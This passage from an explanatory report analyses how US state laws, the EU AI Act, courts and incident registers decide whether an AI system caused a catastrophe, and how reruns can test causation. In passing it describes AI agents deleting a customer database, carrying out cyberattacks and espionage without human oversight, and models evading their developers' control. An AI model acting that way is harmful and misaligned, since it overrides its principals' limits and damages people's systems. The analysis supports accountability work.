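The objection is therefore strongest when the attackers can already do the most damage. The team that blacked out part of Ukraine needed no AI, and if a similar team caused a far larger blackout in 2027 with a model doing 90% of the work, the event might well fail the but-for test. The same blackout caused by an amateur using the same model would probably pass.

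## What do laws require instead of strict necessity?

Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have written rules about AI catastrophes, and none of them requires the AI model to be a necessary cause. All three states use the phrase "materially contribute" instead. A factor contributes materially if it adds appreciably to the harm, even if the harm might have happened without it. This test is weaker than the but-for test, but the laws aren't broader overall, because they cover only a few kinds of model behaviour and exclude much of the sabotage described in the previous section.

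### How courts decide what caused a harm

Courts usually apply the but-for test to find the actual cause of a harm and then consider proximate cause, which often depends on whether the harm was a foreseeable or probable result. Some courts replace the but-for test with a looser one, under which conduct is an actual cause if it was a "substantial" or "contributing" factor. These courts still require proximate cause, so a defendant can escape liability if the link between the conduct and the harm was too remote.

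The U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows how much can depend on whether the law requires a necessary cause or only a contributing one. Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if a death "results from" the use of the drug the defendant sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received 20 years.

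The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, although nobody disputed that Burrage had sold the heroin. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that in ordinary English one thing results from another only if it would not have happened otherwise. If a baseball team wins 1–0, its victory results from its one home run, but if it wins 5–2, nobody would say that the victory resulted from an early home run that did not change the outcome. Scalia added that federal courts read "because of", "based on" and "by reason of" in the same way, and that Congress could have written "contributes to" but had not.

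The experts' evidence was stronger than the outcome suggests. One of them said that without the heroin Banka's death would have been "very less likely". If she meant there was a one-in-five chance that he would have died anyway, the heroin was 80% likely to have been necessary. That would satisfy a civil court, which decides on the balance of probabilities, but not a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

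The government proposed a compromise in which a drug would count if it added to a combined effect, such as a mixed-drug overdose, that was itself a but-for cause of death. This resembles the earlier suggestion to group AI agents together and apply the but-for test to the group. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to read that rule into the statute. It noted that a leading textbook on injury law had proposed something similar in 1984, when no judicial opinion had yet approved it. A lawmaker who wants to count AI systems together should therefore write that rule into the law and not expect judges to supply it.

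Scalia also objected that nobody could say how large a contribution had to be. He asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and answered, "Who knows." By the formula from the section on baselines, the probability that the drug was necessary for the death would be about 33%, 13% and 5%. In all three cases the victim would more likely than not have died anyway, so this is a serious objection to any law that sends people to prison for contributing to a death.

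A state court interpreting a civil reporting duty could still reach a different answer. The ruling came in a criminal case, where courts resolve doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour. The Court also left open what happens when two causes are each enough to kill. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but not with the idea that the same words must have the same scope in every law.

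### California's two attempts

California's legislature first tried to regulate the largest models with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, covers critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. The word "enabled" includes harm that a person does with a model's help. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted only if the model conducted it or provided "precise instructions" for it, and if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

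The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would in practice often apply the but-for test, considering whether the malicious actor could "have just caused the harm anyway". It based this prediction on the bill's exclusion for harms that the developer's own activities had not caused or materially enabled. But that exclusion only repeats the phrase it is supposed to clarify, so a judge could have decided that a chatbot materially enabled an attack that would have succeeded a month later without it.

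California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it. The law does not define "materially contribute".

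SB 53 contains a limited version of the but-for test, because it excludes risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A rival company's chatbot therefore does not count as an alternative source, which matches the baseline recommended earlier. SB 1047 was more lenient. It excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from anything except the large models the bill regulated, so an answer from a smaller model would have counted as an alternative.

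The public-information exception can give a different answer from the but-for test in either direction. Suppose a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner a recipe that also appears in an old textbook he would never have found. The chatbot was necessary for his attack, but the exception excludes the risk. Suppose instead that an AI agent carries out an attack that ten hired hackers could have carried out just as well. The agent may not have been necessary, but the exception doesn't apply, because the agent did the work rather than supplying information.

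Another exception covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This protects developers when their model is part of a larger product and another part of the product fails. The exception adds little to the definition, which already requires a material contribution. If Kiro, the agent in the Amazon outage, had been running on a server that crashed for unrelated reasons, either the definition or the exception would have excluded the crash.

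The law uses different wording again to define the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. These include harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". If a Californian court followed the reasoning in *Burrage*, "causing" would bring back the but-for test for losses of control. Reading "resulting from" the same way would change little, because the risk that has to materialise is only a risk of material contribution. So the causal link needed to make a catastrophe reportable might be much weaker than the one needed for a smaller loss of control.

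Updates to the law may not correct this. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but the list of definitions in AGORA covers only the terms that determine which models and companies the law regulates, not the causal wording.

### New York and Illinois

New York changed the causation standard in its AI safety law after passing the law but before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. As in California, the harm had to come about in specified ways, either through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human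 intervention.

The bill also contained a rule for harm done by an "intervening human actor", someone who steps in between the developer and the victim. Such harm would count against the developer only if three conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety procedures.

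The bill would therefore have kept the causal chain intact after some deliberate crimes that courts would normally treat as breaking it, while still protecting developers from crimes they could not have expected. "Probable" is a demanding standard, because a developer with millions of users can foresee that somebody will attempt an attack, but an attack by any given user is very unlikely.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the RAISE bill as narrower than California's law because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The bill set that condition for harm inflicted by an intervening human, but not for harm that a model did by itself.

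The amended act, published by the New York State Senate (2026) and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the rule on intervening humans. It adopts California's "materially contribute" standard, along with its list of model behaviour and its exceptions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes the shift from plans to prevent "critical harm" to a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The rule on humans made more sense in the earlier bill, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act mainly requires developers to publish and report, so who is at fault for a crime matters less.

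Developers keep one protection from the earlier text. Nothing in the act prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. So a company can report an incident and still argue that its model was not responsible.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definition of catastrophic risk begins with the same words as California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its definitions closely track those of the other two states. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its outside audit requirement follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The three states share a causal standard that no court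 has interpreted for AI.

### Indirect harm in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including a single death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike California's definition, it doesn't list dangerous model behaviours.

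"Indirectly" describes how many steps may separate the AI system from the harm, not whether the system had to be necessary. If an operator shuts down a power station because an AI system's forecast was too low, and the grid then fails, the forecast led to the blackout indirectly but may still have been strictly necessary. Anthropic's 2023 definition required the cause to be both necessary and direct. A drafter has to decide separately how many steps to allow and how strong the causal connection at each step must be.

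The European reporting rule is less strict about proof than about causation. Once the duty applies, a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident when it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it can't wait until it is certain.

### A proposal to make developers pay

The American laws described so far mostly penalise companies for failing to publish plans or report incidents, and don't make developers compensate the victims of a catastrophe. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced technology, proposed a model bill for state legislatures that would require this. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm "caused by" a model. Under strict liability, they would have to pay even if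 they had taken every reasonable precaution, as companies that use explosives already do.

The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage could add up over twelve months, so a model that killed two people a week could meet the threshold. SB 53 would not cover that case because it requires a single incident.

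The bill does not define "caused". An American court would probably start with the but-for test, so the bill may have a stricter causation requirement than the reporting laws, along with far stricter consequences. The bill uses proximate cause only to decide which developers share liability. A company that trained the original model could be liable together with one that later modified it, unless its contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. Victims could collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies could then divide it according to each one's causal contribution.

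The bill doesn't state what happens when a human deliberately causes the harm. It prevents developers from arguing that a model acted autonomously, and it aims to give victims a remedy without requiring them to prove the "absence of human control", which suggests that a saboteur's involvement would not defeat a claim. If a developer has publicly released a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the bill limits liability to "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years.

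The findings at the start of the Future of Life Institute's bill oversimplify causation by tracing any catastrophe that a model causes to the choices of the people who built and released it. Those choices may have been necessary, but in version A of the blackout, so was the grid company's decision to let software operate the breakers. The bill would exempt that company as a deployer, so victims would have to rely on other laws to hold it liable.

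Other proposals would require victims to prove more. In a copy of the AI LEAD Act on congress.wiki, a federal bill introduced in the Senate, one route to damages requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care over a product's design and that this failure was a proximate cause of the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from SB 315, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms even if its model was a necessary cause, provided that the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety documents.

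### Two blackouts under each text

Suppose the blackout is large enough to meet every text's threshold. In version B, nobody uses the AI forecast. In version C, a saboteur opens the breakers himself after a chatbot polishes his phishing email. The last column adds a variant in which the saboteur gives an AI agent the company's name, and the agent breaks in and opens the breakers on its own. The chatbot and the agent both run on models large enough for the laws to cover.

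| Text | Causal wording | B: unused forecast | C: polished email | The agent attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Caused or materially enabled | No | Only under a catch-all for other grave harms | Yes |
| SB 53 | Materially contribute | No | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Caused or materially enabled, with a rule on intervening humans | No | No | Unclear, because a human gave the order |
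| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Materially contribute | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Materially contribute | No | Probably not | Probably |
| EU AI Act | Directly or indirectly leads to | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Caused by | No | Only if he would have failed without the chatbot | Only if he would have failed without the agent |

Every text excludes version B, as the company and forecasting definitions did. If an operator had relied on a forecast that was too low, the European definition would probably include the blackout, but the American state laws would still exclude it. Those laws regulate large general-purpose models, not load-forecasting models, and a mistaken forecast is not a crime, a weapon or an escape from control.

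Version C shows that a law with a weak causal test can still be narrow. Under SB 53, the chatbot's contribution to the blackout doesn't matter, because a chatbot that edits an email for a human is not acting without meaningful oversight. The blackout would not be reportable as a catastrophic risk even if the saboteur could not have succeeded without the chatbot, whereas the but-for test would then count it as AI-caused.

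The agent variant has the opposite result. If the saboteur would otherwise have hired a hacker who did the same damage, the agent was not a necessary cause. But the agent carried out the attack, so it contributed materially, and SB 53 covers the case.

The oversight condition refers to "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" but doesn't specify that the human must be well-intentioned. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the operators approved the move from exploring networks to attacking them and decided what to steal. A developer could argue that this was meaningful supervision, even though the supervisors were the attackers. If a court agreed, an attack would be less likely to count the more carefully the attacker managed it. SB 1047 avoided this problem for attacks on infrastructure by covering any cyberattack the model conducted, supervised or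 not.

### Why lawmakers loosen the test

One reason is that necessity is hard to prove, as the heroin case showed even with a body, a toxicology report and two experts. To show that a saboteur needed a chatbot, an investigator has to establish what the saboteur would have tried without it. The developer also holds much of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill, argues that requiring victims to prove negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when design and training decisions are hidden inside a few companies' laboratories.

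That argument supports removing the need to prove fault. Under the institute's bill, victims would not have to show that the training was careless. They would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and the same companies often hold the logs that might show what it did. SB 1047 dealt with this more directly, as it would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could accurately and reliably attribute a model's actions, and the resulting harms, to that model. That duty could make a causal test usable, however strict it is.

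Another reason is that several parties often contribute. Like Anthropic's 2023 wording, a law that applies the but-for test to each company separately can miss an attack that could have been carried out with any of several similar models. The more companies build dangerous models, the easier it becomes for all of them to avoid responsibility. "Materially contribute" prevents this, because the model the attacker used contributed to the attack even if another would have worked.

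The phrase also works for the two AI agents that each disconnect 600 MW when a loss of 500 MW is enough to collapse the grid, because each agent's contribution is plainly material. It works less well for 1,000 agents that each switch off 1 MW, because a judge might consider a thousandth of the total too small to matter. The lack of a definition would be a problem here, and state courts have already disagreed about similar language. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a Texas court in 1893 treated an act that "contributed materially" to a result as a cause even if other acts would have produced the result anyway, while an Arkansas court in 1991 refused to find causation when the other causes were clearly sufficient and the defendant's act was clearly insufficient.

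Timing is probably the strongest reason for reporting laws not to require strict necessity. Californian legislators wrote that early reports let the government respond to emerging risks, and New York's legislators used similar language. New York will require a report within 72 hours of the developer learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the same standard in Illinois. Nobody could settle in three days what would have happened without a model. The experts' final report on the Iberian blackout appeared the year after the blackout, and Amazon and its critics still disagreed about Kiro months after the outage.

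A mistaken report also does fairly little harm. California and New York both let developers amend reports and exempt them from public records laws. Suppose that missing a real incident is 20 times as bad as filing an unnecessary report. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the incident is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A rule that required the model to be more likely than not a necessary cause would set the threshold at 50%, about ten times as high.

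### What a looser test costs

Over-reporting is a danger because an office that receives a report whenever an AI model played an appreciable part in an accident may overlook the few that matter. The yearly totals could also mislead people. California must begin publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents in 2027, and New York in 2028. A reader who took every reported catastrophe as AI-caused would overstate AI's effect, because some would have happened without AI.

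This objection is weaker than it sounds for the state laws, because their lists of model behaviour and thresholds for death, injury or damage already exclude nearly everything. As far as the public accounts show, they exclude every agent incident described earlier. The objection has more force against the European definition, which has no such list and can apply to a single death. But regulators may want to know about a serious accident involving a high-risk system before anybody has worked out the cause.

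Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reports that critics of the 2025 bill also considered its scope too broad and its definitions far too vague. (It misstates the threshold for critical harm as 100 million injured people, when the bill required 100.) Scalia's question about percentages applies to "materially contribute" as well. A developer with 72 hours to decide whether to report would want to know whether a 15% increase in risk is material, and none of the texts specifies this. The penalty for getting it wrong is limited, though. In New York it is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text.

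The more serious objection is that a developer could pay for harm that would have happened anyway. The reporting laws mostly avoid this problem, because filing a report does not make a company owe victims anything. The objection matters much more for liability. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defends strict liability on the economic ground that companies will create too much risk unless they pay for the harm they cause. But that argument depends on the difference the company's activity makes, so charging a developer for a loss that victims would have suffered without its model deters too much.

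In the figures from the section on baselines, three of 1,000 regions with AI dispatch have a major blackout in a year, and one of those blackouts would have happened without AI. If each costs $4 billion, the total is $12 billion, of which AI added $8 billion. A law that held the developer liable for every blackout its system materially contributed to could make it pay the full $12 billion.

The but-for test does not necessarily do better. A civil court with only these statistics would find it two-thirds likely that AI was necessary for each blackout. That is more probable than not, so the developer would again owe $12 billion. Now suppose that AI dispatch raises the yearly risk from 0.1% to only 0.15%. We would expect three blackouts among 2,000 regions, one of them added by AI. The probability that AI was necessary for each blackout is one third, so every claim fails and the developer owes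 nothing, although AI added $4 billion in damage. Awarding each victim the loss multiplied by the probability of necessity would produce the right total in both cases ($8 billion and $4 billion), but it would undercompensate people whose blackout AI did cause.

American employment law once used another compromise, which the U.S. Supreme Court describes in a footnote to *Burrage*. If a worker showed that discrimination was a substantial or motivating factor in a decision, the employer had to prove that it would have made the same decision without the discrimination. Congress later amended the statute to remove the requirement of but-for causation.

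For AI, the same arrangement would mean that victims who showed the model materially contributed to the harm would win unless the developer could prove that the harm would have happened without it. That puts the burden of proof on the company that holds the logs, and it still protects a developer whose model made no difference. It works best in a case like version A, where the developer could run the dispatch system and the older controller on the same sensor readings. In version C, neither side knows what the saboteur would have done after a failed email, so whoever has to prove it will probably lose.

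## What evidence would show that the harm needed the AI system?

Few entries in public registers of AI incidents contain evidence that the AI system was a necessary cause of the harm, because the editors work mostly from news reports and establishing necessity takes an investigation. AI investigators have an advantage over plane crash investigators because they can often run the same system again in the same situation.

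### What the registers count

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". The word "implicated" alone could cover the unused forecast in version B of the blackout, but the editors now apply a stricter test. Under Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, they exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system.

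This test excludes version B. It probably also excludes the CrowdStrike outage, since the guide rules out a similar case in which a company's AI programme exposed employee data because of conventional access controls. The test excludes the relay case too, because a blackout that starts five seconds later is substantially the same blackout.

One weakness of the test is that it doesn't specify what editors should imagine in place of the AI system. Another is that editors apply it to published accounts, with a final "60-second check" before they finish an entry. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database records allegations and does not rule on every claim, and that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation.

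The OECD's monitor has no but-for test. It uses the definition quoted earlier, under which an AI system may lead to harm "directly or indirectly". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models have sorted news events since November 2024. The categories are incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The models classify each article about an event, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

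Counts from either register can be too high or too low. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, so some entries involve no harm. One entry can cover many victims, and a disinformation campaign and a single episode within it can each have an entry. The OECD's monitor is likely to count an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event. Both registers miss harms that journalists never hear about. Neither measures how much people use AI, so neither can give a rate of harm.

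Even a register that applied the but-for test perfectly would not give the number of AI-caused harms. Suppose its editors accept 1,000 events with an average 70% chance that AI was necessary, and reject 500 with an average chance of 30%. We would expect 850 AI-caused harms, 700 among the accepted events and 150 among the rejected ones, but the published total would be 1,000. If the register recorded a probability for each event, its editors could add up the probabilities to get the expected number.

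### What studies of the registers have found

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

 

A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions and found that they still differed, mainly over whether an event without actual harm can count.

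Reporting forms also differ in how they ask about causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template that asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves definitive root causes to a later report. The OECD's reporting framework asks whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Neither answer shows whether the AI system was necessary, since a contributing factor may or may not have been. The methods for finding causes are also unsettled. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in August 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not yet described how to do one.

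*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, compares AI incidents with what companies tell investors. It combines three registers into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two thirds (6,129) came from the OECD's monitor. The researchers rescreened the monitor's reports before including them, checking whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it.

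Two language models then coded the incidents. On a sample of 100, the main model's labels matched a human coder's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two models agreed less on which organisation had deployed the system, with a kappa as low as 0.66 in one run. The labels cover the kind of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which organisations were involved, but not whether the harm would have happened without AI. High agreement also shows only that coders read the same articles in the same way, so if an article wrongly blames an AI system, both coders will probably repeat the mistake.

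Records often lack even basic facts, such as when the harm began. That date was missing for 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, so they had to use the date in the register instead. An investigator who doesn't know when the harm began can't be sure that the AI system acted first.

CSET requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. But a coding form published by the AI Incident Database tells annotators to accept the link if, among other things, the harm "may not have occurred" otherwise. That is much weaker than "probably would not have occurred", since even a 20% chance that the harm would not have occurred would be enough. CSET's first set of more than 200 incidents was not a random sample, so CSET checked its categories of harm against a random set of 200.

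Much of the causal coding in an older study was inferred. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, labelled 41 incidents with each system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. They marked 49% of the labels as "known" and the rest as only "potential". They describe goals as nearly always known. If all the goals were known, only about 39% of the labels for technologies and technical causes were.

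Better reporting would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) drew on more than 750 incidents and concluded that it can be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened but for the AI system, because the question concerns something that did not happen. They thought people should still report incidents, since aviation and cybersecurity manage with similar uncertainty.

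### How accident investigators test each link

Accident investigators make the but-for question easier by dividing it into smaller ones. Why-Because Analysis, a method that the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this explicitly and builds on Lewis's account of counterfactuals. It works roughly as follows:

1. State exactly which harm needs explaining.
2. List the relevant facts and the evidence for each.
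3. Work backwards from the harm. For each pair of facts, ask whether the later one would have happened without the earlier one, and draw a link only if it would not.
4. Check whether the causes listed for each fact were enough to produce it. If they were not, look for a missing cause.
5. Stop at facts that need no further explanation for the purpose of the investigation.

In the 2003 blackout, the first Ohio line to fail would have stayed in service if someone had cut back the trees below it, so the graph links the overgrown trees to the line's failure. It is less clear whether the alarm failure should be linked to the operators' failure to cut off demand, because they might not have done so even if their alarms had worked. The graph doesn't remove that doubt, but it shows that whether the software failure was a necessary cause depends on this link.

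The check for missing causes also helps with overdetermination. In the case of the two AI agents that each cut 600 MW, neither cut passes the but-for test, so the graph would contain only high demand and low reserves. Those could not have brought down the grid alone, so an investigator would notice that a cause was missing.

Even if each step in a causal chain was necessary for the next, the first step may not have been necessary for the final harm. When an agent disables a failing relay and then opens the line itself, each link passes the necessity test, but the chain as a whole does not. A definition that requires necessity therefore also requires testing whether the harm would have happened without the first step.

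The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the "probable cause" of an accident and often adds factors that contributed to it. The board distinguishes them by how important it judges them to be, and a factor in either group can be necessary for the accident.

An official finding of probable cause can leave out an AI failure that was also necessary for the harm. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have stopped in time, and so would a car that recognised the pedestrian. Both failures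 were therefore probably necessary, but a register that copied only the probable cause would record a human error.

### What an AI case adds

Investigators need a record of what the AI system did, when, and with what permissions. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping logs of users' interactions, agents' actions and changes to tasks or permissions, along with organisational records such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. The organisational records help to show what the company would have done without the agent.

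Precise timing can reverse a first impression of whether a human or an AI system was in control. According to CSET, US road safety regulators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A record that showed only who was in control at impact would list the driver in all of these crashes.

Investigators also need the exact version of the model. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so testing today's version may reveal little about the one that did the damage. If investigators can recover that version, its instructions and the state of the systems around it, they can rerun the incident.

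Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer database during a routine repair. Investigators recreate the situation on an isolated copy and run the same agent 100 times, and it deletes the database in 30 runs. They then give 100 engineers the same task and access, and two delete the database.

The formula from the section on baselines gives a probability of 1 − 2/30, or 93%, that the agent was necessary for the deletion. Both groups faced the same situation, so confounding is not a problem. The true figure is higher if the agent sometimes avoids a deletion that an engineer would have made. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the deletion rates are wide, from about 21% to 40% for the agent and from 0.2% to 7% for the engineers. Even if the rates were 21% for the agent and 7% for the engineers, the probability would be two thirds.

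That the agent behaved properly in the other 70 runs is a weak defence, because in the real incident it did delete the database.

The reruns compare the agent with an average engineer, who may differ from whoever would have been on duty that day. If two reckless engineers would delete the database every time and the other 98 never would, the agent made no difference on a day when one of the two would have had the job. Engineers may also be more careful when they know they are in a test. If they would have deleted the database 10 times in 100 during real work, the probability that the deletion needed the agent falls to 67%. Agents, too, can misjudge whether they are in a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for a simulation.

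The reruns also don't show that the database would have survived without the agent. If there was a 10% chance that a failing disk would have destroyed it that night anyway, the probability that the agent was a necessary cause of the loss is 0.93 × 0.9, or about 84%.

Investigators can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The other figures in the table are invented too.

| What the investigators change | Deletions in 100 runs | What the result tests | Probability that it was necessary |
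|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers replace the agent | 2 | The use of AI | 93% |
| Another company's model replaces the agent's | 24 | This particular model | 20% |
| A person must approve every deletion | 0 | The lack of an approval rule | Close to 100% |
| The instructions mention that customers use the database | 6 | The incomplete instructions | 80% |

The first two rows can both be right, because the accident required an AI agent but probably not this particular one. The last two rows show human lapses that were probably necessary too.

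Amazon could use a rerun with engineers to test its claim that a person could have caused the Kiro outage. Reruns would help much less with version C of the blackout, because they can't recreate a saboteur's decisions.

### Missing records and the burden of proof

The records needed for a rerun will often not exist. Paeth and colleagues note that a company's logs may not cover the relevant activity, and that someone may corrupt or destroy them. Customers can also adapt a model or connect it to their own systems, so its developer may not know the configuration that failed. Keeping everything would create a privacy problem, because the logs contain users' private data.

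The company that holds the records usually also decides whether to disclose the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their study of securities filings. When a company does investigate, it can influence the result without falsifying anything. Suppose the agent deleted the database only after hours of failed repairs, but the company's reconstruction starts with a fresh agent, which deletes it in 3 runs out of 100. Compared with 2 in 100 for the engineers, that lowers the probability of necessity from 93% to 33%. An outside investigator should therefore choose the starting conditions, or at least be able to change them.

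When the evidence is incomplete, the result depends on who has to prove what. In an ordinary civil claim, the victim must show that the agent was more likely than not a necessary cause. If the agent deletes the database in 30% of runs, the victim must show that engineers would delete it in fewer than 15%. If ten engineers were tested and none deleted it, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With twenty engineers and no deletions, the upper limit would be 14%, just under the 15% threshold. A court might not require that much confidence, but the victim would still need the model, a copy of the company's systems and enough engineers to make a fair comparison.

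The company already has most of this evidence, which strengthens the case for the compromise from American employment law, under which the company would have to prove that the harm would have happened anyway. It could do so with reruns, or with records showing that its staff had planned the same deletion. In a criminal case, the prosecution should still have to prove that the harm needed the AI system.

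A register doesn't need a burden of proof, because nobody pays damages when an editor adds an entry. Its editors can mark necessity as unknown, much as Pittaras and McGregor marked uncertain labels as potential. A compensation claim has to be decided even when evidence is missing. If victims have to prove that the agent was necessary, a company gains by keeping few logs. Putting the burden on the company gives it a reason to keep them, because they are its best chance of showing that the agent made no difference.
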